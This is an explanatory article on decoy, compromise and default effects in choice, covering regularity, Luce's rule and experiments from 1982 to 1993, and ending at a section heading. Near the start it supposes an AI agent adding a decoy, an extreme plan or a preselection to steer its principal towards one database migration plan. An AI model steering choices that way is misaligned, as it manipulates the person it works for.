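# Decoy, compromise and default effects: how the options on a menu change what people choose, and what this means for an AI that offers the menu

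## What standard choice theory says a menu cannot do

Decoy, compromise and default effects are changes in what people choose that come from how a set of options is put together, even though the options themselves stay the same. The decoy effect, also called the attraction or asymmetric dominance effect, occurs when adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option makes the option now in the middle more popular. The default effect occurs when preselecting an option leads more people to end up with it. Marketing researchers, psychologists and economists have studied these effects since the 1980s, mostly in shoppers, students and employees. They matter for AI because AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, now write multiple-choice questions for the people they work for.

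### One question and three ways to change it

Suppose a company has told an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database. Two plans would work, and the agent must ask its principal, the person it acts for, to pick one. Plan A takes 2 days and has a 90% chance of causing no downtime. Plan B takes 6 days and has a 99% chance. A firm with a Friday deadline may want A, while a hospital may well want B.

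The agent could add a plan to this menu that takes 7 days and has a 97% chance of no downtime. It could instead add a plan C that takes 12 days and has a 99.9% chance. Or it could keep only A and B and tick B in advance. Each change may draw the principal towards B without making B faster or safer.

We can draw the plans as points on a map, with speed increasing to the right and the chance of no downtime increasing upwards, so that right and up are both better. A lies at the lower right and B at the upper left. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. On the map, the dominating point lies above the other, to its right, or both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since each is better on one axis. The two candidate additions compare with A and B as follows.

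| Added plan | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, 97% | 5 days slower, 7 points safer: neither dominates | 1 day slower, 2 points less safe: B dominates it |
| C: 12 days, 99.9% | 10 days slower, 9.9 points safer: neither dominates | 6 days slower, 0.9 points safer: neither dominates |

The 7-day plan is therefore a decoy, an added option that is dominated by one of the original options but not the other. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported the first decoy experiment and introduced the names researchers still use for the three roles. B is the target, which the decoy should help, and A is the competitor, which it should hurt. A plan with 7 days and an 88% chance would be worse than both A and B on both attributes, so it would give no reason to favour either. To count as a decoy for B, a plan has to take at least 6 days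 and have a chance of no downtime above 90% and no higher than 99%.

Huber and colleagues distinguished several placements within that region. A plan with 8 days and 99% would widen the range of durations, B's weak attribute, and might make B's 6 days look less slow. A plan with 6 days and 97% would leave that range unchanged and add a level of safety between A and B, which might draw attention to B's strong attribute. The 7-day, 97% plan does both, but a reader has to compare two numbers to notice that B beats it.

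Plan C is different because no other plan dominates it, and a cautious principal could sensibly choose it. Adding it changes B's position. B used to be the slower and safer of two plans, and is now the compromise option, between the extremes on both axes. Another way to create a compromise option is to add the middle option itself. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, offered students one toothpaste rated 45% for fresh breath and 75% for whitening, and another with the two ratings reversed; the three-option version added a toothpaste with 60% on both. In this design the middle option has no earlier share to compare with. Students in a control group, who saw only the three-option menus for six products, chose the middle option in 53 of their 108 choices. That is well over a third, but it doesn't show that the middle position helped, since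 many people may just like balanced products. To show that the menu has an effect, a study must offer the same option on at least two menus.

### Regularity

The quantity to compare is the choice share, the fraction of people, or of occasions, on which an option is chosen from a given menu. For a single principal who answers once it is a probability. Write P(x; S) for the share of option x when the menu is S. Regularity is then the condition that

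P(x; S) ≥ P(x; T), for every option x in S, whenever T contains everything in S and possibly more.

In standard choice theory, adding options to a menu cannot raise the share of people who choose an option that was already there. If 60 of 100 principals choose A and 40 choose B from the short list, then at most 40 can choose B once the list also includes the 7-day plan.

We should expect this if each principal ranks all possible plans and takes the highest-ranked one on offer. Anyone who takes B from the longer list ranks it above everything else there, including A, so they would also have taken B from the shorter list. Lengthening the list can therefore reduce the number of people who choose B but cannot increase it. This holds however much rankings differ between people or change from day to day, as long as the menu itself does not alter them.

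A decoy provides an unusually sharp test of regularity. If nobody chooses the 7-day plan, the shares of A and B must still add up to 100%, so any change means that one of them has risen, which technically violates regularity. Huber and colleagues thought such violations would be fairly uninteresting, even if statistically significant. They made the more specific prediction that the target would gain share.

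### Luce's rule and the constant ratio

Regularity puts a ceiling on a share without predicting what the share will be. A much more specific theory came from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose book *Individual Choice Behavior* appeared in 1959. Luce gave each option x a positive value v(x) and made its share equal to that value divided by the sum of the values of everything on the menu:

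P(x; S) = v(x) / V(S), where V(S) is the sum of v(y) over all options y in S.

To get the ratio of two shares, divide one by the other. The common denominator cancels:

P(A; S) / P(B; S) = [v(A) / V(S)] / [v(B) / V(S)] = v(A) / v(B).

When each option's share is its value v divided by the sum of the values on the menu, the ratio of two options' shares does not depend on what else is available. This principle is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose v(A) = 3 and v(B) = 2. With only these two plans on the menu, A gets 3/5, or 60%, and B gets 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If plan C is added with a value of 5, the values sum to 10, so A gets 30%, B gets 20% and C gets 50%. Both A's and B's shares halve, so their ratio is still 1.5. Regularity also follows, because a new option with a positive value increases the denominator and so reduces every existing share.

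Forecasters liked this rule because they could use it to predict a new brand's effect with very little data. Under the rule, the new brand takes customers from the old ones in proportion to the shares they had. By 1982, as Huber and colleagues noted, researchers had built the assumption into models of soft-drink purchases, college choice and transport. The economist Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model, which is closely related, computes the options' values from their attributes. Testing whether the ratio is constant requires menus of more than two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that Luce's axiom places no restriction on choices when every menu is a pair, because there is no larger set in which the ratio could change.

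Luce's rule has trouble with dominated options even without a decoy effect. Suppose that half of all principals would take the 7-day, 97% plan over A, because they care about downtime, and that half would take A over B. Under the rule, the 7-day plan and A then have equal values, and so do A and B. The 7-day plan and B must therefore also have equal values, so half of all principals should take the 7-day plan over B, but hardly anyone would, because B is both faster and safer. Huber and colleagues argued more generally that no single scale of value can include both finite distances between A and its two rivals and an infinite distance between B and an option it dominates. Luce avoided the problem by restricting the rule to menus without dominated options. Other theorists supposed that people first eliminate dominated options and then choose among the rest, in which case adding a decoy should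 leave the split at 60 to 40.

### Two buses and a car

The constant ratio can also fail when the chooser is behaving sensibly. In the usual example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, so each option has a 50% share. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. Under Luce's rule, the red bus has the same value as the blue one, so each of the three options gets a third. That would mean the commuter becomes less likely to drive just because some buses are a different colour. The sensible prediction is that the car stays at 50% and each bus gets 25%, which raises the ratio of car to blue bus from 1 to 2.

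Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, traces the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Instead of buses, Debreu's example used a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor.

The bus example illustrates the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options it resembles. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky built the effect into a theory called elimination by aspects. In this theory, a chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option remains. A commuter who first picks "bus" can then separate the two buses only by colour, so the buses split the commuters who want a bus.

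Regularity still holds in this example. The car stays at 50% and the blue bus drops to 25%, so no original option has gained. Tversky's theory also satisfies regularity, as does Blavatskyy's model, built to accommodate Debreu's objection, when a menu grows from three options to four. Experiments once supported regularity too. Huber and colleagues cite a 1963 study of choices among gambles in which regularity held but the constant ratio did not, and a 1977 remark by Luce that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

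The similarity effect and the decoy effect predict opposite results for the migration plans. The 7-day plan is close to B on the map and far from A. If it behaves like the red bus, any support it attracts should come mainly from B. Under the decoy effect, adding the 7-day plan would make B more appealing, so B would gain support.

A failure of regularity can be reasonable. Huber and colleagues repeat two examples that Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley devised in 1974. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and does not want one that a neighbour could also buy. If the shop gets a duplicate of the first hat, she becomes more likely to buy the second. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish can order it once the restaurant adds a dearer one. Both people follow a rule about the whole menu, and their choices make sense given that rule. A principal could also have such a rule.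 Someone who refuses to take the slowest plan cannot choose B from the short list, but can choose it once a 7-day or 12-day plan is added. These explanations depend on the chooser having that particular rule, whereas the bus example requires only that people notice when two options are nearly the same.

Plan C needs more care than the decoy because people will actually choose it. If adding C changes the shares from 60% for A and 40% for B to 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for C, B's share has fallen, so regularity holds. But if C had drawn from both in proportion, A would have 42% and B 28%. B has lost only 5 points instead of 12 and has caught up with A. A compromise effect can therefore break the constant ratio without breaking regularity, so whether a result counts as a violation depends on whether one looks at B's share of all choices or only at its share relative to A. Huber and colleagues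 suggested that earlier experiments had missed failures of regularity because the added options took so many choices from the old ones that the loss hid any shift between them.

### Why a default tests something else

When the agent ticks B in advance, the menu still contains only A and B. Regularity and the constant ratio both compare menus with different options, so the tick cannot violate either. The theory predicts no default effect, because P(B; S) depends only on the set S, which contains the same two plans with or without the tick.

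Presentation independence is the assumption that the same options should yield the same choice, however someone presents them. It is logically separate from the principles about adding options, so people could respect one and violate the other. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2021) derives McFadden's model from four assumptions, including presentation independence and, separately, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

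A default is the option that is preselected or that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. The default effect is how much an option's choice share changes when it becomes the default. Its size depends on whether the comparison is with having no default or with having another option as the default. Suppose 40% of principals choose B when the agent preselects nothing, 55% when it preselects B and 30% when it preselects A. The default effect for B is 15 percentage points compared with no default and 25 compared with A as the default.

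A default effect also does not show by itself that anyone's preference has changed. A principal may take the preselection as advice, and it is not a mistake to accept advice from an agent that has spent the morning studying the database. The two kinds of default in the definition also differ in practice. The principal still has to press a button to confirm B if it is only preselected. But if the agent will start on B after an hour without a reply, a principal who is in a meeting for that hour gets B without comparing the plans.

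## 1982 to 2002: inferior and middle options change choices

### Six product categories and four kinds of decoy

Huber and colleagues ran their 1982 experiment with 153 students in undergraduate and graduate business classes. The students chose from two or three options in each of six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. They saw only two numbers for each option. For a beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind taste test. For a restaurant, they were the driving time and the number of stars for food.

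In one beer example, the target costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while the competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The researchers tried decoys in four places around the target.

| Kind of decoy | Price and quality | What it changes | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80, 40 | Quality spans 30 points instead of 20 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80, 30 | Quality spans 40 points instead of 20 | 13 points |
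| Frequency | $2.20, 50 | Adds a third price between the other two | 4 points |
| Range and frequency | $2.20, 40 | Does both | 8 points |

The gains are averages over product categories. With two beers, the competitor's 20-point lead in quality spans the whole range, but adding a third beer rated 30 doubles the range, so the lead spans only half of it. If students moved to the target because that lead looked smaller, the extreme decoy should have worked better than the moderate one, but it didn't. A frequency decoy might make the 80-cent difference in price seem larger, but its 4-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The combined decoy, like the 7-day migration plan, is harder to recognise as inferior, and Huber and colleagues suspected that it worked less well than the range decoys for this reason.

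Averaged over all kinds of decoy, the target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points. The gain was 16 points for televisions, 13 for cars and about 10 for restaurants and beer, but only 3.8 for film and 2 for lotteries. Without a decoy, about three-quarters of students preferred one film to the other, and the same was true of the lotteries. That uneven split doesn't explain the small gains, because the televisions also started at 75% to 25% and had the largest gain.

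Some of the variation is probably noise, because only 33 to 40 students saw each combination of target and decoy. The target gained share in 18 of the 24 combinations and lost it in the other six. In one group of 37 students, 62% chose a television that only 25% chose when there was no decoy. Leaving out that result would lower the overall average gain to about 8 points.

### How the design shows a breach of regularity

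To test regularity, the researchers had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later from menus without the decoys. This gave 552 pairs of answers, each pair from the same person. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Only 2% of choices went to the decoy.

In 69 cases, a student chose the target when the decoy was there and the competitor when it was not. In 40 cases, a student did the reverse. If the decoy had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Adding the 8 cases in which a student took the decoy instead of the target makes the comparison 69 to 48, which is significant only at the 10% level. Huber and colleagues thought the effect was small here because many students repeated their answers from two weeks before.

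There is another way to test regularity that does not need the two-option menu at all. Suppose one group sees A, B and a decoy for A, which we can call D(A), while a similar group sees A, B and a decoy for B. Regularity implies that A's share in the first group is no higher than its share against B alone. It also implies that B's share in the second group is no higher than its share against A alone. Those two-option shares add up to 100%, so

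P(A; {A, B, D(A)}) + P(B; {A, B, D(B)}) ≤ P(A; {A, B}) + P(B; {A, B}) = 1.

Regularity has failed for at least one option if the options' shares, each measured when that option is the target, add up to more than 100%. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) reports such a case in a study of 372 marketing students. In that study, 43% chose a $1.90 beer when it was the target and 77% chose a $2.80 beer when that was the target, for a total of 120%. The total for a pair of cars was 138%.

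As with defaults, the size of a decoy effect depends on the baseline. The $1.90 beer had a 31% share with no decoy, 43% with a decoy that favoured it and 19% with a decoy that favoured its rival. Its gain is 12 points over having no decoy, but 24 points over having a decoy that favoured its rival. Researchers have reported both figures, and the second is usually larger.

### The middle of a menu

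Simonson mainly wanted to know how people choose when they are unsure what they want. He proposed that they look for the option with the best reasons behind it, and that beating another option on the menu is one such reason. This fitted the decoy effect, but other researchers had already found that effect, so explaining it was a weak test. He therefore used the idea to make a new prediction, that being in the middle should also count as a reason, since a person who cannot decide which attribute matters more can say that the middle option offers some of both.

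One of his tests used five calculators. Each step up the list added 8 functions and raised the chance of a repair in the first two years by 2 percentage points. Different groups of students saw three neighbouring calculators from the list:

| Menu | 8 functions, 1% | 16 functions, 3% | 24 functions, 5% | 32 functions, 7% | 40 functions, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% | 47% | not offered | not offered |
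| 2 | not offered | 26% | 45% | 29% | not offered |
| 3 | not offered | not offered | 36% | 40% | 24% |

The 16-function calculator's share fell from 48% to 26% when it moved from the middle of the menu to the edge. But its rivals also changed, so tougher competition could explain part of the drop. The 24-function calculator's share was similar at the edge of menu 1 (47%) and in the middle of menu 2 (45%), but position may still have mattered, because hardly anyone chose the 8-function model on menu 1, which left the 24-function calculator with only one serious rival there.

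A safer comparison uses two calculators that appear on both menus. Of the choices that went to either the 16-function or the 24-function model, the 16-function model took 48/(48 + 47), or 51%, on menu 1 and 26/(26 + 45), or 37%, on menu 2. Similarly, the 24-function model took 61% against the 32-function model when it was in the middle of the menu and 47% when it was at the edge. If the constant ratio held, neither share should have changed.

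Simonson made 11 comparisons of an option's share of choices when it was the middle option and when it was not. The comparisons covered calculators, mouthwashes, televisions, apartments and calculator batteries. On average, the share was 17.5 percentage points higher when the option was in the middle, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant.

The battery results are especially informative because students could see the third battery but not choose it, so it could not take choices from the other two and hide a shift between them. With only two batteries on the page, 57% of students chose one that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and 43% chose one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. When the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery, the 12-hour battery became the middle option and its share rose to 66%. When the unavailable battery lasted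 16 hours instead, the 14-hour battery became the middle option and its share rose from 43% to 60%.

### Choices that people expect to defend

If people choose by looking for reasons, these effects should be stronger when they expect to have to explain their choices. Simonson told some of the students that their answers would stay confidential. He told the rest that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them.

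The decoy effect was stronger in the students who expected an evaluation. When answers were confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer if the decoy favoured it and 57% if the decoy favoured its rival, a gap of 10 points. When students expected an evaluation, the shares were 87% and 53%, a gap of 34 points. Averaged over the two beers and two cars, the gap was 17 points larger for students who expected an evaluation.

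Simonson also fitted a version of McFadden's logit model with an extra term for being the target. Being the target multiplied the ratio of an option's share to the competitor's by about 3.2 for an average student with confidential answers, and by about 5 for students who expected an evaluation. In the original model, which keeps the ratio constant, this multiplier would be 1.

Expecting an evaluation made little difference, though, when the decoy favoured the $1.90 beer. Of the students who expected one, 44% chose that beer, compared with 42% of those whose answers were confidential. Simonson guessed that they expected their classmates to approve of the better beer, and that this influenced their choice as much as the decoy did.

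The evidence that expecting an evaluation strengthens the compromise effect is mixed. A pilot study with 147 students found a significantly stronger effect when students expected an evaluation. In the main study, the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant. Simonson pointed out that students at two of the three universities had not taken the warning about evaluation very seriously, and that the difference was significant at his own university. He analyzed his university separately to make sense of an inconsistent result, so the analysis is more a reason to repeat the experiment than evidence for the prediction.

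A further study suggests why the two effects might respond differently. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to various choices. They thought the class would be less likely to criticise someone for choosing the target, and that this choice would be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for choosing a middle option, but didn't think it would be easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy", but 65 of the 100 said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tends to avoid middle options.

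### What people said while they chose

Simonson then asked 23 first-year graduate students to think aloud while choosing, and dropped two who kept falling silent. On the menus with a decoy, the remaining students chose the target in 68 of 82 decisions. In 27 of those 68, they began by saying that one attribute was more important, so they might well have chosen the target without the decoy. In the other 41, they talked for longer, more often called the decision difficult, and more often mentioned both the advantages and the disadvantages of what they chose. Only 39% of these 41 choices matched the importance ratings that the students had given beforehand, compared with 82% of the 27.

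One student had rated the importance of distance in a supermarket as 10 out of 10 and variety as 4 out of 10. The student first chose supermarket A because it was the closest, but switched to C after noticing that it had more items than B and was half a mile closer. That comparison doesn't show whether C is better than A, and by the student's own ratings, A was the better choice.

People who chose the middle option also thought for longer. Their spoken reasoning exceeded the median length in 71% of cases, compared with 32% for people who chose an option at the edge. Most people who chose the middle option gave its position as a reason, for example "I'll take the middle alternative".

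These recordings fit the idea that people use such relations to break a tie after failing to decide from the attributes alone. They are less direct evidence of how often this changes the outcome, because all the students saw the same menus and nobody made the same decision without the third option. Someone who cares equally about two attributes may also take longer to decide and have a good reason to choose the middle option.

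### Tradeoff contrast

In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky proposed two principles that together cover the decoy and compromise effects. They tested the principles in 22 experiments with 100 to 220 participants each.

Tradeoff contrast means that an option becomes more attractive when comparisons among other options make its tradeoff between attributes look good, and less attractive when they make it look bad. Suppose one computer has 960K of memory and costs $1,200, while another has 640K and costs $1,000. The bigger computer offers 320K more for $200, or about 63 cents per K. If each extra K costs $2 among the other computers on the menu, 63 cents looks cheap and more people should choose the bigger computer. If each extra K costs 20 cents, fewer people should choose it.

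Options on earlier menus can also affect a choice. In one experiment, students chose among gifts that combined cash with coupons for a book or a compact disc, knowing that one of them would receive a gift they had chosen. In the first three choices, an extra coupon meant giving up $5 in cash for half the students and $15 for the rest. All the students then made the same two choices, in which an extra coupon meant giving up $10. Students who had seen the $5 price chose the gift with more cash 73% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen the $15 price.

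A similar experiment with computer memory gave similar results, but buyers in that experiment could reasonably use earlier prices to judge what memory normally costs. This explanation is much less plausible for the gifts, because a student who knows that a book is worth $10 to them has no obvious reason to change that value after seeing an unrelated offer for $5 or $15.

A decoy is an extreme case of tradeoff contrast, because the target is better than the decoy on at least one attribute and no worse on the other. Simonson and Tversky tested this with pens. They told students that some of them, picked at random, would receive $6 and could trade it for a pen. One version offered only an elegant Cross pen, while the other also offered a pen from a lesser-known brand that the researchers had chosen because it was unattractive.

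| Option | Without the unattractive pen | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $6 | 64% | 52% |
| Cross pen | 36% | 46% |
| Unattractive pen | not offered | 2% |

The Cross pen gained 10 points when, under regularity, it should not have gained any. The example is striking because the choices had real consequences and pens are familiar. But the statistical evidence is weak. With 106 students in one group and 115 in the other, the 10-point difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the researchers could report significance only at the 10% level.

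Another test used samples of paper towels and facial tissues that students could pick up and inspect. The good towel's share was 63% when the menu also included a poor towel and 52% when it included a poor tissue instead. The good tissue's share was 42% with the poor tissue and 28% with the poor towel. Both differences are statistically significant, so the decoys affected choices. But by the test given earlier, 63% and 42% add up to 105%, close enough to 100% that sampling error could account for the excess. An experiment can therefore find a decoy effect without giving strong evidence against regularity.

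### Extremeness aversion and a worked case

The other principle, extremeness aversion, is that an option is more attractive when it lies between others on the menu than when it is at an extreme. Simonson and Tversky derived this from loss aversion, the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. When people compare options, they may likewise weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. This would favour the middle option, which has only small disadvantages compared with either extreme, while each extreme has a large disadvantage compared with the other.

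To test it, they took three Minolta cameras from a shopping catalogue, with their pictures, descriptions and prices. A group of 106 people chose between the two cheaper cameras, and another group of 115 chose among all three.

| Camera | Price | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

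The 3000i is the target, because adding the most expensive camera makes it the middle option. The X-370 is the competitor. When the menu has only these two cameras, 50% of people choose the target.

If the new camera had drawn from the other two in proportion to their earlier, equal shares, its 21% would have left them with 39.5% each. The 3000i actually got 57%, which is 17.5 points more, and the X-370 got 17.5 points less.

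To measure the effect, we set aside the people who chose the new camera and look at how the rest divided:

57 / (57 + 22) = 57 / 79 = 0.72.

The target's share against the competitor rose from 50% to 72%, a compromise effect of 22 percentage points. The effect is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

The 3000i's share of all choices also rose, from 50% to 57%. A real increase would violate regularity too, but 7 points is roughly one standard error for groups of this size, so the experiment is strong evidence against the constant ratio but only weak evidence against regularity.

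The result also reverses the similarity effect, since the 7000i is closer in price to the 3000i but took its share from the X-370. One sensible explanation is that people learned something from the longer list, such as how much a good camera can cost. Simonson and Tversky tested this by showing another group five cameras, including these three, before anyone chose, and found the same pattern.

### When the middle option does not gain

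A middle position helps less if the option is a bad deal. Simonson and Tversky offered people a computer with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 840K for $1,400, so extra memory cost $2 per K. They added a middle option, either a computer with 760K for $1,175, which is cheaper than that rate implies, or one with 720K for $1,225, which is more expensive.

On a two-option menu, 64% chose the well-priced middle computer over the cheapest one. On the three-option menu, the middle computer got 72% of the choices that went to either of those two. For the badly priced computer, the corresponding share fell from 41% to 26%. Tradeoff contrast predicts both changes, because a third computer helps people notice whether a price is good or bad. The individual comparisons in this set of tests went in the predicted direction, but not all were statistically significant.

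Sometimes people avoid only one extreme, a pattern Simonson and Tversky called polarization. They found it repeatedly when options differed in quality and price. When people chose between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, 51% chose the cheaper. When the researchers added a $64.99 player, 48% chose it, 43% chose the most expensive and 9% chose the cheapest. The new option thus reduced the cheapest player's share by 42 percentage points and the most expensive player's by only 6.

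They suggested that people see quality as the purpose of the purchase and price as only a means to it, so the lowest quality of three options seems harder to accept than the highest price. Whatever the reason, adding a moderate option to a menu may draw more people away from one end than from the other.

### Retirement savings

Beers and cassette players are small purchases, and a person who chooses badly can choose differently next time. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler studied a much larger decision, how to invest savings in a defined-contribution retirement plan. Employees in these plans build up their own savings and often have to choose the investments themselves.

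Benartzi and Thaler (2002), in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, showed employees the range of outcomes they could expect from the portfolio they had picked and from the median portfolio among their colleagues. Most preferred the median portfolio to their own. This suggests that many people's original choices were not a reliable guide to what they wanted. It is not a compromise effect, because the median describes what other employees had chosen, not a position on a menu.

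Benartzi and Thaler also found that the same portfolio was more attractive when it was listed between a safer and a riskier one than when it was at the end of the list. But the middle option's level of risk depends on the menu. If one plan offers portfolios with 20%, 40% and 60% in stocks, and another offers 40%, 60% and 80%, an employee who takes the middle option will have 40% in stocks under the first plan and 60% under the second. That difference could last for decades.

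Benartzi and Thaler attributed their results partly to investors not having well-defined preferences. Logue (2003), in a digest also called *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, mentions another possibility, that employees may not know enough about investments. Better information could help someone who knows how much risk they want but not which fund provides it, though it would do less for someone who has never decided how much risk to take.

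In *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Savings Plans* (2001), the two economists had already studied how employees divide their money among several funds. According to Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, participants based their allocations largely on the mix of funds in the plan. Some followed a 1/n rule, dividing their contributions equally among the n funds available. If s of those funds hold stocks and the rest hold bonds, a saver following the rule puts s/n of the money in stocks.

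A saver who divides money equally among the funds on offer puts 50% in stocks when the menu has one stock fund and one bond fund. If the employer adds a second stock fund that holds nearly the same shares as the first, the saver puts two-thirds in stocks and so takes more risk. Luce's rule wrongly predicts this kind of shift in the example of the red and blue buses, but here real people do shift their savings this way. Changing the number of funds of each kind is enough to cause the shift, without adding an inferior or middle option.

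Data from existing plans can make this effect look larger than it is. An employer whose staff like stocks may offer more stock funds, and its employees would then hold more stocks even if nobody followed the 1/n rule. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to vary the funds regardless of what employees want.

### Students, hypothetical purchases and numbers

Apart from the retirement studies, nearly all of this evidence came from students filling in questionnaires in class. Simonson and Tversky repeated several of their problems with business executives, but most of their participants were students. Most of the choices were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to think about, for example, how a beer would taste.

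There were exceptions, including the gifts and the pens. Simonson and Tversky describe an unpublished experiment in which Payne, James Bettman and Simonson had people choose among bets and then play one for money. Bets were on average 17% more popular when they dominated another bet on the menu. So real stakes did not remove the effect, at least when the options were simple combinations of odds and prizes.

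The use of numbers was a more serious worry. Huber and colleagues described a car's ride quality with a score, where 100 meant it rode like a Rolls-Royce and 60 like a Jeep. Few buyers can say how much petrol they would give up for 10 points on this scale, but anyone can see that 80 is more than 70. Such scores make the target easy to compare with the decoy but hard to compare with the competitor. In 1987 the marketing researchers Srinivasan Ratneshwar, Allan Shocker and David Stewart argued that the decoy effect arose largely because people found the numbers meaningless and the products unfamiliar. When they explained the numbers more fully, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

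Simonson and Tversky replied with catalogue pictures and towels that people could touch. They still expected both of their principles to matter less when people have settled preferences, such as for a brand they buy every week. Huber and colleagues, and later Simonson, also expected that longer lists and more attributes would make it harder to notice that one option beats another. These concerns proved important, because many later experiments with pictures and richer descriptions found no decoy effect.

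Huber and colleagues proposed a direct test in 1982. A shop could add a decoy coat to its range, or a mail-order firm could print decoys in some of its catalogues and compare sales. Ten years later, Simonson and Tversky offered only an anecdote. The retailer Williams-Sonoma sold a bread maker for $275 and then added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the cheaper one almost doubled. There were no comparable shops without the $429 machine, so the increase could also have come from a growing interest in baking bread at home.

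## 1988 to 2006: preselected answers in insurance and retirement savings

Defaults have been easier than decoys to study outside the classroom. Every employer or government that offers a choice has to decide what happens to people who don't reply. When it changes that rule, researchers can compare people from before and after the change. But the study that started this work relied mainly on questionnaires.

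### The option already in place

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, hypothetical decisions to make. In one version of an investment question, the student had inherited money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. In other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of these four. The question said that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant, so they gave students no real reason to leave the money where it was.

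Each student saw only one version. The researchers could therefore compare an option's share when it was already in place, when another option was in place, and when the list was neutral. They combined the results of six such questions, on subjects from job offers to car colours, and fitted two equations:

share when already in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is in place = 0.83 × neutral share

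These are the shares we would see if 17% of students kept whatever they had and the other 83% chose as they would from a neutral list, although the equations don't show whether students divided this way. An option with a neutral share of 50% gets 58.5% when it is in place and 41.5% when its rival is. That is a gain of 8.5 percentage points over the neutral list and 17 points over having its rival in place. One of four equally popular options rises from 25% to about 38%. An option that 90% of people would choose anyway gains less than 2 points, because few people would otherwise choose something else.

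Every student had to mark an answer, so the effect can't come from people not replying. But the option already in place always came first on the list, while the researchers varied the order of the neutral lists. Some of the 17 points could therefore be due to the order of the options.

Existing arrangements also influenced how much people chose to allocate. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farms. All of them had the same information about what the town and the farms needed. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000.

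Samuelson and Zeckhauser then looked at real choices of health insurance by Harvard University staff. In 1980, 62% of enrolled staff had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and those who took no action each year stayed in their plan. Other plans later became more popular with new staff. If existing staff had compared the plans every year, they should have made similar choices to new staff of the same age.

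| Age in 1986 | Blue Cross/Blue Shield share, first enrolled 1985 or 1986 | Blue Cross/Blue Shield share, first enrolled by 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 31 | 6% | 27% |
| 32 to 41 | 12% | 33% |
| 42 to 51 | 23% | 43% |
| 52 to 61 | 25% | 50% |

In most years, fewer than 4% of staff changed plans. The main exception was 1985, when Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version with higher deductibles and 466 people moved to it from the standard plan. Both versions let patients choose their own doctor, which suggests a good reason for staying put. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years may lose something by joining a different plan, while a new employee may not. The table shows that existing staff tended to keep their plans, but some of the difference between them and new employees may reflect what they really wanted.

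Samuelson and Zeckhauser's other field study, of a retirement fund for teachers and academics, shows why keeping an earlier choice is not enough to establish a bias. Every year, members could change the split of their future contributions between bonds and stocks at no cost, yet after an average of 12 years in the fund, only 28% had ever done so. But new members mostly chose similar splits to old ones, so most old members may have had no reason to change.

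### Car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

The neighbouring American states of New Jersey and Pennsylvania both changed their laws to let drivers buy cheaper car insurance if they accepted a limited right to sue after an accident, but the states set different defaults. New Jersey drivers got the limited right unless they paid extra for the full one, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower premium. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that 20% of policies in New Jersey included the full right to sue, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania.

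That is a difference of 55 percentage points between making the full right the default and making the limited right the default. Both states set a default, so we can't tell how much each one moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Drivers who ignored the choice got the cheaper policy in New Jersey and the more expensive one in Pennsylvania.

A comparison of two states is still weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. Premiums, courts and drivers' attitudes to lawsuits may all have differed between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Stronger evidence would come from comparing people in one place, with the same prices, before and after a change of default.

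### A company changes its enrolment rule

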